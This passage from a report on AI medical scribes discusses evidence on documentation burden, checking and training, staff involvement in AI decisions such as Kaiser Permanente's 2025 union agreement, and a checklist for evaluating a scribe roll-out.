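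Interviews, KidsAbility's time figures and the paediatric ward in Heidelberg provide the evidence for fixing forms first. Managers on the Heidelberg ward cut documentation, but they also changed several other things. Merging forms is slow, since insurers, regulators and other services may each require their own.

No trial has compared usage quotas with free choice, so the case against quotas rests mostly on reasoning. The third Dietvorst experiment adds a little support, because people who had to use the model liked the process less. A hospital without quotas loses a way to push reluctant staff who might have benefited, but it can still ask them why they stopped using the tool.

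There is stronger evidence for giving practitioners time to check notes, since error rates in dictated notes fall sharply when people check them. But this checking could use up the time a scribe saves. In the JAMA study, the heaviest users saved only 27 minutes per eight scheduled hours. If those hours hold 16 half-hour visits, less than two extra minutes of checking per visit would cancel the saving. A clinic that wants careful checking may have to accept that the scribe saves little time, and that its main benefits are a lighter mental load and more attention for patients.

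Staff also need time to learn. Irvine clinicians described their training as generic, and one said that people without practical guidance may resort to trial and error and give up. They asked for training by role and specialty, and for a standard way to obtain patients' consent so that each clinician did not have to invent one. Guo and colleagues also recommend a standard checklist for reviewing drafts. These proposals come from interviews, and researchers have not yet measured whether such training or checklists reduce errors in AI-drafted notes.

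### Giving staff a say

Practitioners can also help decide which tools to buy and when to withdraw them. The most ambitious arrangement is at Kaiser Permanente, whose telephone nurses complained about monitoring. In August 2025 it agreed a text on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff. *AI and Technology* (2025) provides for timely communication about new technology that affects people's roles and workflows.

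Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks. Their paper, *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describes a national task force of five union and five management members, which will hear about planned tools, discuss concerns and make recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of front-line staff and managers will propose problems for technology to solve. The agreement provides for staff input at every stage, from identifying the problem to evaluating the result.

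The two sides argued most about when that input should begin. Union negotiators wanted it to start while the organisation was still defining the problem and comparing solutions. Managers doubted that this could work, because some plans are confidential and many parts of Kaiser make their own technology decisions. The agreement leaves the task force to work out a process. The KidsAbility case shows why the timing matters. If a centre consults its therapists only after choosing a note-writing tool, they cannot tell it that notes are not the problem in time to affect the choice.

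The task force can recommend but not veto, so it is weaker than the clause the union describes at Mission Hospital. Its results are not yet known. Kochan and colleagues are not entirely detached, since Kochan had presented a framework for involving workers to both sides before the talks. The process took a lot of time, with the AI subgroup spending more than 150 hours in discussion after a conference of about 380 union and management leaders. According to Kaiser Permanente (2026), staff ratified the wider contracts only after two stoppages, one of them a five-week strike, although the case study describes pay and other economic issues as the contentious part.

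The telephone nurses interviewed by The Markup belong to a union outside the Alliance, so their complaints are not a test of the agreement. They do show that an employer can work closely with some staff on AI while others feel watched by it. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, reports that workers also shape AI investments and tool design at HCA and the Mayo Clinic. Nurses at HCA, however, have complained that its scheduling software ignored their preferences.

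Involving staff can also become a way of winning them over. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. This is useful to an employer, but reassuring staff about a tool they can't change doesn't give them any control.

Design decisions need to involve the people who will use the tool. Goettl, the nursing officer whom Hagland interviewed, would include both an informatics nurse and a triage nurse in the redesign of an emergency department, because one person rarely has expertise in both software and triage. He also notes that some AI companies employ doctors but no nurses.

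There is very little evidence that involving practitioners improves the notes themselves. The best example is again KidsAbility, where speech therapists helped to write the templates. Evidence from the Midlands gives some support for the right to withdraw a tool, as GPs there exposed the scribe's faults when they stopped using it.

### A checklist for evaluating a roll-out

Evaluations tend to focus on time, which is easy to measure. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, a study of a European health system, used clinicians' estimates of the time per note as its main outcome. The estimated time fell from 6.7 minutes to 4.7.

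Hospitals that look only at overall quality scores can also miss differences in accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 overall and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mostly because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. On accuracy, the AI notes scored slightly lower, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83, though with 18 pairs that difference may be chance.

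The amount of editing is just as ambiguous, because a draft may go unedited either because it needs no changes or because nobody has read it. In the Hawaii pilot, clinicians told Harvey and colleagues that 21% of notes needed no edits.

The checklist below therefore covers control and skill as well as time. "Tested" means researchers have measured the item in practice or in an experiment.

| What to measure | How | What it rests on |
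|---|---|---|
| Time on notes, during and after working hours | System logs, compared with colleagues who do not have the tool yet | Tested. Clinicians' own estimates often exceed the logged saving |
| Errors and omissions | A sample of signed notes, checked against recordings before deletion | Tested for drafts, but hardly at all for signed notes |
| Usefulness to the next reader | Note length, and asking colleagues what they could not find | Length tested, usefulness mostly from interviews |
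| Control | Whether staff can leave the tool off without penalty, how long a template change takes, and why people stop using it | Interviews |
| Quality of checking | Practice notes with planted errors, and the share that staff catch | Tested with radiologists' images. For notes, an argument |
| Skill | A note written without the tool before the roll-out and every year after it, scored by someone who does not know the year | Argument. Colonoscopy studies used a similar method, with mixed results |
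| Use of the saved time | Changes in appointments, unpaid hours and time with patients | Appointments and hours tested in a few studies, the rest from interviews |
| Power to withdraw the tool | A named group that includes practitioners, with grounds for stopping agreed in advance | Argument |

The logs and the skill test need a baseline, which a hospital can only collect before it introduces the tool. A small practice could not manage the whole list, but it could compare ten signed notes a month with their recordings and ask everyone who stops using the scribe why they stopped.
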